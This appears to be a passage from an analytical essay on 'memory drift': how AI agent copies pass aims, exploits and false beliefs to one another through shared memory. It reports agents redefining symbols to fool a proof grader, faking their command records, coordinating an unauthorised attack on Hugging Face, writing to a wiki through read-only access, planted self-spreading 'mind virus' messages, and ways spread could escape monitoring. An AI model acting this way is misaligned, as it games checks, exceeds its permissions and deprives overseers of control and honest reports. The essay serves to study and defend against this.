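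A short warning stopped almost all of the spread. In a paragraph added to the agents' instructions, the researchers described mind viruses and told the agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. The action messages then stopped spreading, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its instructions. The researchers then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to refine their messages to get past the warning, but after more than 150 versions, none had got further than one agent.

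This is encouraging, but it may carry over only partly to shared memory. Every successful message in the study had to include an open request to spread it, which a warned agent can easily recognise. A note in a shared store needs no such request, because it stays there and later copies see it anyway. It can therefore look like ordinary advice, such as "Take AI welfare into account when you plan experiments."

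The researchers found no lasting spread outside the laboratory either. They searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, after excluding a large spam campaign. About 2,000 looked like attempts to start a mind virus. A few accounts wrote most of the posts in each cluster of these attempts, and when they stopped, the other accounts soon stopped too. The study's imitation of Moltbook gave similar results because agents trusted public posts less and unrelated posts drowned out the message.

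Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. The experiments bear on Mallen's argument because they show that some models will adopt an aim from another agent's text, save it and pass it on. The experiments can't show how often an aim would arise or spread without help, because the researchers planted every aim and wrote the messages to be contagious. Many of the agents also had no work to do when they met, which made them easier to persuade.

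### Would all copies respond alike?

Copies with identical weights tend to be persuaded by the same arguments, which could help a disposition spread. If an unusual situation leads one copy to a conclusion and it records its reasoning in shared memory, the note recreates part of that situation for every copy that reads it.

The copies' similarity can also protect them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action messages even when they were already in its own standing instructions, removing the text and warning the other agent. If all of a company's copies run on a model like this, there is no susceptible minority from which such a message could spread. But this resistance is specific to certain kinds of content. GPT-5.4 never adopted AI supremacy, yet it was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5.

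Context makes copies of one model differ as well. In the experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents were most receptive when they had no task and their standing instructions were blank. Giving them coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because the infected agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. An average adoption rate can therefore hide large differences. Suppose the 5% in the team store consists of a 50% chance in one tenth of the tasks, say those that plan new experiments, and no chance in the rest. A search for similar records will mostly show notes about planning to other copies that are planning. If all 500 readers belong to this group, then

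$$R = 0.02 \times 500 \times 0.5 = 5,$$

and the disposition grows quickly among these copies although the company-wide average suggests that it should die out.

Copies of a model can have different goals even though their weights are identical. In August 2026, Anthropic's security testers reported that instances of Claude with conflicting goals had each decided they were under attack and released self-replicating malware against one another, according to *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*. A copy with a secret aim couldn't count on other copies to help just because they run on the same model. It would first have to change their goals.

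### Deleting notes faster than copies write them

One objection to premise 5 is that the developer has a great advantage over the copies. The developer can reset the store, and most copies will be willing to help find suspicious notes, at least early on.

A company doesn't need to catch every harmful note. In the company-wide store, $R$ falls from 2.5 to 1 if the company removes 60% of the harmful notes before any copy reads them. It could also let copies read the notes, as long as it deletes each one before 1,000 copies have read it.

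How hard it is to correct the notes in time depends on how fast they are read, which $R$ does not measure. If the 2,500 tasks that read a note are spread evenly over 28 days, the company has about 11 days to find each note, and without any correction the number of cases doubles roughly every nine days. A careful weekly review could keep up with this. If the same number of tasks read the note within a single day, the company has less than ten hours, and cases double about every seven and a half hours. Faster copies that share more of their work would therefore make correction harder, even if they were no easier to persuade.

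The company also has to notice the problem. Suppose people review one task in 10,000, chosen at random, and always recognise an affected one. On average, they would find the first only after about 10,000 affected tasks, by which time the copies would have written some 200 notes. Asking the copies to report suspicious notes would be quicker, but Redwood Research points out that a copy that agrees with a note may choose not to report it. Reporting therefore becomes less reliable as more copies adopt the aim.

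Another objection is that the first attempts would probably fail and alert everyone. A copy that suddenly develops an aim hasn't chosen when to do so, and at most times it would be hard to change a store unnoticed. Mallen replies that copies without a good opportunity might not try, so the attempts could come mostly from copies that have a chance of succeeding. That is plausible for copies that can wait to pursue their aims, but they would also have to judge correctly when nobody is looking. Redwood Research considers today's models too unreliable, too poor at hiding and too weak at long-term planning to do this well. For these reasons, Mallen thought in 2026 that such a spread was "quite unlikely right now", but he expected these limits to disappear as models improve.

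## What agents did in 2025 and 2026 when they could read each other's output

Papadopoulos and colleagues planted the ideas whose spread they measured. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, AI systems picked up unwanted conduct from each other's output, or from their own, although nobody had set out to test for this. A system could pick up a fact, such as the answer to a test question; a technique for getting past a check; a belief about enforcement, such as that nobody punishes cheating; or an aim. Only a new aim would in itself be a change of values. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because an agent that already wants to pass a test needs only a technique to start cheating.

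### A flaw in the grader

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents, all running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each agent had a mathematical persona and an isolated workspace. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. They could post on a public board, message one another and browse a shared library, to which the system added every proof the automatic grader accepted. The agents were told to produce genuine proofs and that any attempt to bypass the check would fail and earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this.

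The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture without changing the conjecture's text. This is like proving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes after redefining "prime" to mean any whole number. The statement looks the same but is now trivial. The grader accepted proofs of this kind, and by 12:43 the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

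The trick spread mostly through the library. Agents that browsed it for good techniques found the fake proofs, worked out the trick and wrote it into their own reference files. No one had to recommend it, because the library kept whatever the grader accepted. In the same way, a memory store that scores its notes by on-time releases would keep the rule to delete failing tests. Fake proofs also took far less work than real ones, so they accumulated quickly.

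DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups. Nine were exploiters, which dismissed the rules and used the flaw. Five were converts, which held back at first and then cheated too. Another 24 were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and protested. The remaining 62 never noticed the flaw and kept working on real proofs until there were no problems left. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 cheated. That is 37%, much higher than the headline rate of 14% for all 100 agents, but most of the 38 still refused to use the flaw.

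### Why five agents changed their minds

The converts matter most for memory drift because their conduct changed during the run. Some had seen fake proofs pass the grader and enter the library without consequences, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others reacted to the competition, in which the system gave each problem permanently to whichever agent submitted first. An agent could be halfway through a real proof when another agent took the problem with a fake one. Import AI reports that some converts gave up on honest work after this happened to them repeatedly.

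The library had therefore passed on a technique and a true belief about enforcement. It is less clear that it passed on a new aim, because every agent's task was already to solve as many problems as it could. The converts now gave less weight to the rule against cheating. As with the unenforced company rule discussed earlier, the library may only have brought out a disposition left by training, or the converts may have taken the organisers' inaction to mean that the rule no longer applied.

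Prover-theta saved the flaw in its own memory as a breakthrough for future runs, and a later agent that read this entry could have cheated from the start. But The Next Web also reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs. If those runs started without the old notes, then the model, the flaw and the competition are enough to start the cheating, and the library mainly affects how fast the trick spreads. The weights almost certainly didn't change, because the whole run took less than an hour and a half.

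### A message board that nobody planned

DeepMind's agents used a library that researchers had built for them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a shared store of their own.

OpenAI was testing models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it got in by retrieving a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

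OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents installed software from the same internal server, and some noticed that they could create folders there. On the evening of July 8, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 created a folder whose name was a request for help. Others answered with folder names of their own. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

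One of the first things the agents shared was how the benchmark generates its flags. They had worked this out within hours, and it let them calculate a flag without breaking into anything. Submitting that flag would have earned a perfect score, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, but agents on the board treated it as real. PHASEONE10841 told a newcomer about the check, and other agents warned new arrivals not to look at the calculated flag, in case doing so spoiled their transcripts.

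Much of what OpenAI's agents did next was an attempt to fool a checker that didn't exist. They believed enforcement was stricter than it was, and this made their cheating more ambitious. The false belief, recorded in a shared store, shaped the work of hundreds of agents for days, though their original aim of passing the test stayed the same. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, had learned that nobody enforced a threat, and some of them cheated as a result.

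The agents also shared techniques, and how well they presented a technique seems to have affected how widely it spread. At least three agents found ways to fake the recorded output of their own commands, but few others adopted their methods, perhaps because these agents hadn't published usable code. On July 9 another agent posted a similar trick for deceiving the developer's test, with code that others could run, which is how agents are supposed to share skills. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had tampered with their records in this way, and about 7% of those in the transcripts eventually did.

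### Why agents joined the attack

No agent had been given the task of breaking into Hugging Face, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time and label the reasons they gave, with more than one label allowed per agent.

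| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the agents' motives. It labeled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The general picture is plausible, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack.

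OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. The agents did adopt intermediate goals from one another. Hundreds dropped other projects and turned to Hugging Face after one agent found a way in and another posted it to the board. But they did so mostly to serve a goal that each had been given at the start. If they had learned that no second model would read their transcripts, most would have lost their main reason to take part.

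Some agents put the group ahead of their own task. Before submitting its answer, an agent might leave behind a script to report on the grading process after the agent had stopped running. The script could only hurt the agent's own result, and without the board nobody would have received the report. This behavior illustrates the point in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has.

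One agent hesitated to end its run for such an experiment because it had a very large budget left. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it gave in: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It already believed that it had spoiled its transcript and would probably fail, so even a weak inclination to help others could have been enough to persuade it, though it may also have adopted that aim from the board. Wijk and colleagues found such an inclination in many transcripts, and OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them receptive. The board gave them a group to help, but the transcripts can't show whether it also made them care more about helping, because there is no comparison with agents that had the same opportunity but hadn't spent days reading the board.

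### What outlasted the agents, and what survived a wipe

The board preserved plans as well as findings. About ten hours after it began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of findings and projects so that the newcomer could take over the research. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and its helpers passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the successor. Stored plans thus guided a new copy, as they might in Agent-4's collective, but they were plans for a task the successor already had.

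Conventions spread in a similar way. An agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, invented mailboxes again, and eventually a third agent saw one and copied the idea. Agents began signing messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity on July 13, and a later set of agents that rediscovered the board adopted the practice. This is the best evidence in the incident that something in the store outlasted the agents that created it, although signing messages is a skill rather than a value.

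The events before the attack were a rough version of the wiping test. OpenAI traces the first notes between agents to training runs in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a message on the server asking others to upload it, and other agents soon found such messages and added their own. By May 26, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet. After the activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased all the messages. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had started two new boards by different methods. The agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other.

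The old messages can't have caused this, since they were gone, but training may have. According to OpenAI, the research model that drove the attack had trained while the earlier board existed. Finding other agents' notes would have helped with some training tasks, so training may have strengthened the habit of looking for them. A capable agent that faces an impossible task and shares a server with others might also independently think of communicating, as the two separate boards suggest. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose.

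The weights had therefore changed before the attack, while agents were already exchanging notes. The weights presumably stayed fixed during the attack, because these were evaluation runs, which test a model without training it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Answers on a German wiki

Another group of agents had been using a public website for storage since May. According to Import AI, they had to look up information on the web and were allowed to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write through their read access and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* gives Reuters' lower count of more than 15,000 edits. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company has since acknowledged the "wiki incident".

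Most of what the agents shared was simple. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes agents trading answers on a timed test, and Import AI adds that they pooled results and techniques for getting around their restrictions. An agent can copy an answer, which may be a fact or only a guess, without changing what it wants.

The agents also tried to protect their store. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a moderator cleaned up the first posts on June 2, and from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19 they noticed that someone was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Protecting a change is one of the three tests of a changed value, but the backups are weak evidence of one, because the pages contained answers the agents needed and they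 could have saved them for that reason alone.

Activity stopped on June 22, probably because OpenAI intervened, and returned briefly on July 1 and 2 on a different topic. If the later agents learned about the wiki from its old pages, then the wiki carried a habit from one task to another, but they may equally have found it on their own. Axios reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered, so shutting down one site didn't remove the opportunity.

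It is harder to establish whether the weights changed in this period. Fortune (2026) describes the agents' work as evaluation tasks, which wouldn't normally update a model. But OpenAI was also training several new research models in May and June, and it isn't publicly known whether any of them were trained on transcripts like these. If one was, its weights could have picked up a shortcut that began on a wiki.

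### Grok and its own posts

The oldest case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users in public on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok could read its own replies on X, so the network served as a kind of shared memory for its copies, although nobody had designed it as one.

xAI blamed a change in the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The change had reintroduced old instructions that told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. According to the company, Grok then echoed extremist posts by users. Musk put it more simply and said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. Neither explanation requires any memory of its earlier replies. With the wrong instructions,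 each copy could have gone wrong separately by answering a provocative post. Training may also have contributed, since other chatbots rarely respond to such posts by praising Hitler.

Another possibility is that some copies read what others had written and continued in the same character. A later statement by xAI about Grok 4, a new model released the day after the episode, makes this more plausible. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the widely shared jokes about the earlier posts and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". The model had new weights, and its training can hardly have included the episode, so the name reached it through public text.

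In this instance, a false belief about the model's identity spread. That could be more dangerous than it sounds, because a model that takes on a character may also take on that character's views, as the overworked agents in Imas's experiment seemed to. But repeating a surname is not evidence of an aim, and xAI dealt with the problem by changing Grok's instructions. The original outburst is a weak example of memory drift, since the instructions, the users' posts and the training could together explain it.

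### Warnings and refusals

Shared stores also helped some agents resist cheating. In DeepMind's run, prover-beta examined the library, realised that the proofs were fake and alerted three other agents. It then wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, filed a bug report and warned everyone on the public board. Another agent guessed that the whole exercise was a test of alignment and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. All of them could see the fraud because the library was open, so DeepMind's researchers argue that cutting off communication would have stopped agents from checking each other's work without preventing the cheating.

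The 24 whistleblowers are good evidence that one note does not sway every copy of a model. They had the same weights and the same rule in their instructions as the 14 agents that cheated. Differences in persona, in what each agent had seen and in the random choice of words were enough to lead some agents to cheat and others to report it. In the earlier model of spread, the chance that a reader adopted the conduct was far below one, even though the library showed that the trick worked and benefited the agents that used it.

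The 62 agents that noticed nothing shouldn't count as further refusals, since nobody knows what they would have done if they had noticed. The warnings also had little effect. They came after the trick had begun to spread, and the complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run. The whistleblowers could not remove a fake proof from the library or punish its author. Prover-rho's public post may even have helped the cheats, because it named the trick. Prover-rho also saved a description of the flaw in its own memory before it quit, so a future agent could learn much the same thing there as from prover-theta's triumphant note. Whether such an entry spreads cheating or caution depends partly on how the writer frames it.

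OpenAI's agents resisted much less. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Agents sometimes enforced limits on each other through the board. When one asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But one agent justified its part in the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Only three to six of the agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

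The two groups differed in too many ways to say why they behaved differently. DeepMind's agents competed for a limited number of problems, so each fake proof hurt the honest agents, while OpenAI's agents faced the same obstacle and benefited from each other's discoveries. DeepMind had also given its agents what looked like a way to contact the organisers, whereas some of OpenAI's agents remarked that they had no way to report what they saw. The models were different too, and the research model was known at OpenAI for its unusual persistence.

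DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents better tools for policing one another, such as ways to dispute a claim and sanctions that start small and increase. In their experiment, most of the agents that knew about the cheating would probably have used such tools against it. OpenAI's agents had already invented some tools of this kind, which let them claim a piece of work, put it on hold or veto a plan. They used these mainly to keep several hundred agents from getting in each other's way during the attack.

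## Whether memory drift is a separate risk from training

The incidents of 2026 don't show how much of the agents' conduct came from memory and how much from training. OpenAI's agents relied on a message board during the attack on Hugging Face, but most of them ran on a model that had been trained while an earlier board existed. If shared memory only brings out tendencies the model acquired in training, better training and pre-release tests would solve most of the problem. If memory can misalign a model that was aligned when training ended, the company also has to monitor that memory for as long as copies use it.

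### Why memory drift looks separate

A developer tests a model with the starting memory $M_0$, or with no memory at all. The copies will later act on $M_t$, which doesn't exist during the tests. This makes memory drift harder to catch in testing than misalignment that comes from training. A model that leaves training with bad aims has to hide them throughout testing and act on them afterwards. Redwood Research points out that a model whose aims change after release had nothing to hide during the tests, so less capable models might become dangerous this way. They would still have to get past the developer's monitoring after release.

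Memory drift also needs no reward. Training scores what a model does and adjusts its weights accordingly, whereas a note can influence another copy just by staying in the store until that copy reads it. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback through shared memory as a kind of implicit self-modification, because agents change the text that will guide them later while their parameters stay the same. After three summaries, the rule about failing tests had turned into permission to delete them, and a company wouldn't find the cause by checking every reward it had used in training. However, many stores rank notes by how well they work, which acts somewhat like a reward.

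Tests also can't reproduce the history of a store. A company might be able to build an artificial store as large as the real one, but Redwood Research doubts that it could imitate the long process in which notes led to other notes, with selection at every step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also describes drift that unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly in any one of them. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, which it treats as an estimate. If that number held for a shared store, copies that together do 10,000 tasks a day would reach it in about two and a half hours.

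The company can avoid some of this difficulty by copying the real store every week and testing the model with it. These tests would catch drift that has already happened, but they wouldn't predict how the store will change.

Erasing the store should undo memory drift, which makes it easier to reverse than a change in the weights. But this works only if the company finds every place where copies have written something that others will read. Experiments by Das and colleagues suggest that agents can pass on goals even without a memory tool. When the researchers removed the tool, agents that they had instructed to be misaligned wrote their goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. A later agent carried out the goal in 11% of runs, compared with 71% with memory and no defence.

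These four points are good reasons to treat memory drift separately when planning tests and monitoring, but they don't show that the unwanted tendency came from memory.

### Dispositions that training left behind

The probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, M)$ depends on the weights as well as the memory, so whenever a note changes what copies do, one can say that training had disposed them to react that way. This is true but not very useful, like saying that anyone who changes their mind after hearing an argument was already disposed to find it convincing.

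Training may leave a particular motive in the model, and memory may supply only the occasion to act on it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, a model that asks before deleting a failing test only because somebody might check looks the same in testing as one that asks because it wants to find bugs. A false note in memory that monitoring has ended would expose the difference after release, but the developer should have fixed the problem in training.

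Much of the evidence from the incidents fits this narrower claim, since the agents that cheated were trying to pass from the start. The experiments by Das and colleagues fit it less well. Their second agent had a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, yet it often carried out the goal that the first agent had stored. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the misaligned goal from the first agent's prompt, so the specific goal came through memory, and training contributed only a general tendency to act on notes. Developers can't simply train this tendency away, because notes are useless to agents that ignore them.

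Redwood Research accepts that training models to be honest and to obey firm rules could slow the spread of bad aims through memory. But a model's motives may not be stable enough for this to last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models motivated mainly by whatever training rewarded, such as high scores, and suggests that this motive might be replaced by a more ambitious one while a copy works on a large real-world project. Training would have produced the unstable motive, but the new goal would have arisen in deployment and could then spread through memory.

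### Does teamwork make copies credulous?

Training may also determine how readily copies believe one another. Suppose a developer trains agents in groups and rewards them for their joint result. An agent can either accept what a peer tells it or check first. Let $q$ be the chance that the peer is right, $L$ the reward lost by acting on a false claim, and $c$ the reward lost to the time spent checking. If checking always finds the error, accepting without checking earns more when

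$$(1-q)\,L < c.$$

Suppose peers are right 95% of the time, trusting a false claim loses the whole reward ($L = 1$), and checking uses up a tenth of it ($c = 0.1$). The expected loss from trusting a peer is then 0.05, half the loss from checking, so training would strengthen trust. If the model later reads a store in which 20% of the notes are wrong, the same habit loses 0.20 per note on average. If peers were right only 80% of the time in training, the agents would instead learn to check.

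Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to adopt answers from peers in their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. When the peers were from the same model family, the closest case to copies that share a memory, the rate rose to 16.4%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

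The effect is fairly small, and it shrank further when the models reasoned before answering. When they did, they followed unlabelled peers in 6.7% of trials and peers from their own group in 8.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that reason about each note may therefore not favour their own kind much.

None of this shows that rewards for teamwork cause the trust. Soffer and colleagues didn't compare models trained in groups with models trained alone. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, to teach models which peers are reliable. If training can teach agents to trust the right peers, it could plausibly teach them to trust too much, but that is conjecture. OpenAI's agents had some training in collaboration and then collaborated on an attack. This fits the argument, but there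 was no comparison group here either. A proper test would train two versions of one model, one on joint rewards and one on individual rewards, and give both the same false notes.

Telling copies to be more sceptical probably isn't a solution. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), instructions that make models resist peers who are wrong also make them reject peers who are right. An agent with only its own answer and its peers' answer can favour either one, but it can't tell which to believe.

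### Two kinds of selection

As a general principle, Redwood Research expects AI systems to develop motives that lead to behaviour that gets those same motives selected. This principle applies to the weights during training and to the notes in a memory store afterwards, so the two processes can be compared.

Training selects more strongly than a shared memory store does. It scores very large numbers of attempts and adjusts billions of weights a little after each batch, while a store keeps or drops whole notes, often without scoring them. Selection in a store is also slow when results take a long time to arrive. If the company judges notes by how much they help on six-month projects, it gets two rounds of selection a year, compared with 365 if it judges them by a day's work. Mallen worries most about patient, long-term aims, and selection by results would favour those very slowly.

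A critic of Mallen's argument expects selection among text notes to be both weaker and gentler than reinforcement learning. The weights don't change, so every new note is written and read by copies of a model that its developer trained to behave well. Text that turns such a model into a schemer should be very hard to find, even in a deliberate search. Notes that encourage a little sloppiness or cheating are much easier to find, and they also have the advantage of paying off sooner.

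The critic also expects the two kinds of selection to go wrong in similar ways. If scheming were an easy way for a note to survive, it would probably have been an easy way to earn a high score in training too. So a model that came out of training without a drive for power is less likely to acquire one from its notes, and the faults most likely to spread are those the developer saw in training. This inference is weaker if the developer worked hard to remove scheming in training but did nothing about the memory store, because the absence of scheming after training would then reflect that work rather than how rare scheming naturally is.

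The experiments on mind viruses partly support the critic, because ideas about AI supremacy spread among agents running on some models but not others. Whether something is "hard to find" evidently depends on the model. Mild selection can still do damage, since the coding agent was only trying to fix software, yet it refused far fewer harmful requests after storing its own strategies.

Mallen's argument doesn't depend entirely on selection, though, because a copy that plans ahead can spread its goal deliberately, without its note having to survive many rounds. The danger of memory therefore depends largely on whether bad notes are accidental or deliberate. The critic's reasoning is persuasive for accidental notes, but there is hardly any evidence yet about deliberate ones.

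What gets selected depends on what the company measures. Training favours behaviour that scores well, while a shared store favours notes that copies find, use and renew. If the company ranks notes by the same score it used in training, both processes push towards the same shortcuts. If nobody ranks the notes, a note may survive because it is short, striking or easy to retrieve. *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) raised the question of ideas spreading in this way years before agents had shared stores. Early copies might mostly repeat ordinary human ideas, but other ideas could spread better once most readers are AIs.

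Text notes are also far easier to inspect than weights, but vector memory would mostly remove that advantage. The critic's case for gentle selection also applies only to text.

### Crossing weights with memory

A company that finds its copies misbehaving can separate the effects of training and shared memory by testing the deployed model with today's memory and with the memory erased, then repeating both tests with a different model. The table gives invented rates at which copies delete failing tests without asking.

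| Deployed model, today's memory | Deployed model, memory erased | Other model, today's memory | Other model, memory erased | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 38% | 2% | The memory moves both models |
| 40% | 39% | 2% | 2% | The deployed model's training |
| 40% | 2% | 3% | 2% | The memory brings out something specific to the deployed model |
| 40% | 39% | 40% | 38% | The task, the codebase or training that both models share |

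Let $y(\theta, M)$ be the rate for weights $\theta$ and memory $M$, with $A$ for the deployed model and $B$ for the other. The difference between the memory's effects on the two models is

$$I = [y(A, M_t) - y(A, M_0)] - [y(B, M_t) - y(B, M_0)].$$

$I$ is only $38 - 36 = 2$ percentage points when the memory moves both models, but $38 - 1 = 37$ points when it brings out something specific to the deployed model.

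A small $I$ doesn't show that training plays no part, because both developers may have trained their models to follow notes, or on much the same human writing. The other model should therefore be as different as possible from the first. Both models should also receive the same notes in their prompts, because otherwise a difference in how they search the store could be mistaken for a difference in disposition.

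Dabas and colleagues ran nearly this test, and their result resembles the first row, since memories of private habits affected all eight models. But the researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the result is better evidence of how models read memories than of what agents would write.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, used histories that models had produced themselves. One model did the first part of a series of shopping, travel or search tasks, and another took over with the first model's full record. They measured how far the second model moved towards the first one's habits:

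$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}.$$

Here $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the averages for a habit, such as search query length, when models $X$ and $Y$ each work from their own history, and $v_{X \to Y}$ is the average when $Y$ works from $X$'s history. If $Y$ normally averages four words per query, $X$ averages ten, and $Y$ averages seven after inheriting $X$'s history, the shift is $3/6 = 0.5$.

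In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model became more careful after inheriting the larger one's history. Each model's performance also shifted toward the other's, even when the same earlier tasks had succeeded in both histories, so inherited mistakes alone can't explain the shift.

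A record can thus transfer habits between models with different weights. Summaries transferred them much less well than full records, which suggests that short notes have less influence than transcripts. The study measured working habits, not values, and its baseline was each model's own history instead of an empty memory. Das and colleagues provide better evidence about goals. They found that weaker models could pass misaligned goals to more capable ones, and that stored goals could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work.

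### Finding the note responsible

If the memory turns out to matter, the company still has to find the note responsible. *DriftGuard* does this by replaying the agent's work from just before an action, once with a retrieved note as it was and once with a version that a model has rewritten to remove the suspicious part but keep the harmless facts. Everything else stays the same, so a different action or outcome points to that note. Because agents vary from run to run, the system repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote.

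This is slow because an agent that retrieved five notes needs five extra replays for every action. *DriftGuard* therefore trains a smaller model on the results to estimate in advance which notes are risky. The replays are still worth doing because a note's appearance can mislead. In the paper's example of an agent that books flights, a routine-looking note caused the damage, while the most suspicious-looking one was harmless.

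The method suits a single harmful note, such as one an attacker planted. Gradual drift may leave ten notes that each permit deleting tests. Rewriting any one of them would then change nothing, so the method would wrongly clear all ten. Testing every combination of five notes takes 31 replays, and testing every combination of twenty takes more than a million. Starting by erasing half the store at a time would take fewer replays.

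Companies may never check the memory if they assume that the model is at fault. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined 64 failures known to be caused by a stored document, and one standard method for tracing failures wrongly attributed all 64 to the model. Retraining the model would leave the document in place. The result comes from planted documents and a single method, so it doesn't show how often companies make this mistake, but erasing the memory before retraining is an easy precaution.

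### From the store into the weights

Memory drift can later cause drift through training, so the two risks don't always stay separate. If a note leads some copies to delete failing tests and the developer trains the next model on their transcripts, that model may delete tests without ever reading the note, and erasing the memory store would not correct it.

Training can also make a rare habit common. Let copies take the shortcut in a share $p$ of tasks, and let the developer keep only transcripts that count as successes. If tasks with the shortcut succeed 90% of the time and other tasks 60%, the shortcut's share of the training data is

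$$p' = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.6\,(1-p)}.$$

Once the shared memory store starts a habit, selection in training can amplify it. A habit that appears in 2% of tasks makes up about 3% of the training data. If each new model reproduces the share it trained on and the developer repeats the process, the habit reaches 54% after ten rounds. With weekly updates, that takes less than three months.

Several things could interrupt this. The developer might filter out the deletions, or count the bugs that reach customers and stop treating the shortcut as a success. The model might also learn to follow the note only when it sees one. This last protection is weak if the training is meant to let the model remember things without having them in context, which is why Redwood Research expects companies to want online training.

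After such an update, the deployed model misbehaves with and without its memory, and the four measurements suggest that the misbehavior began in training. To check this, the company would have to run the old weights with and without the old memory store. If the old model deleted tests only when it had the notes, the misbehavior began in memory.

Some systems make memory drift even harder to separate from training. *RPMem* (2026) condenses past sessions into a learned record and converts it into parameters for the model in use. When the company switches to a new model, it adapts the converter and keeps the record. The lessons then act like weights, but replacing the model wouldn't remove them.

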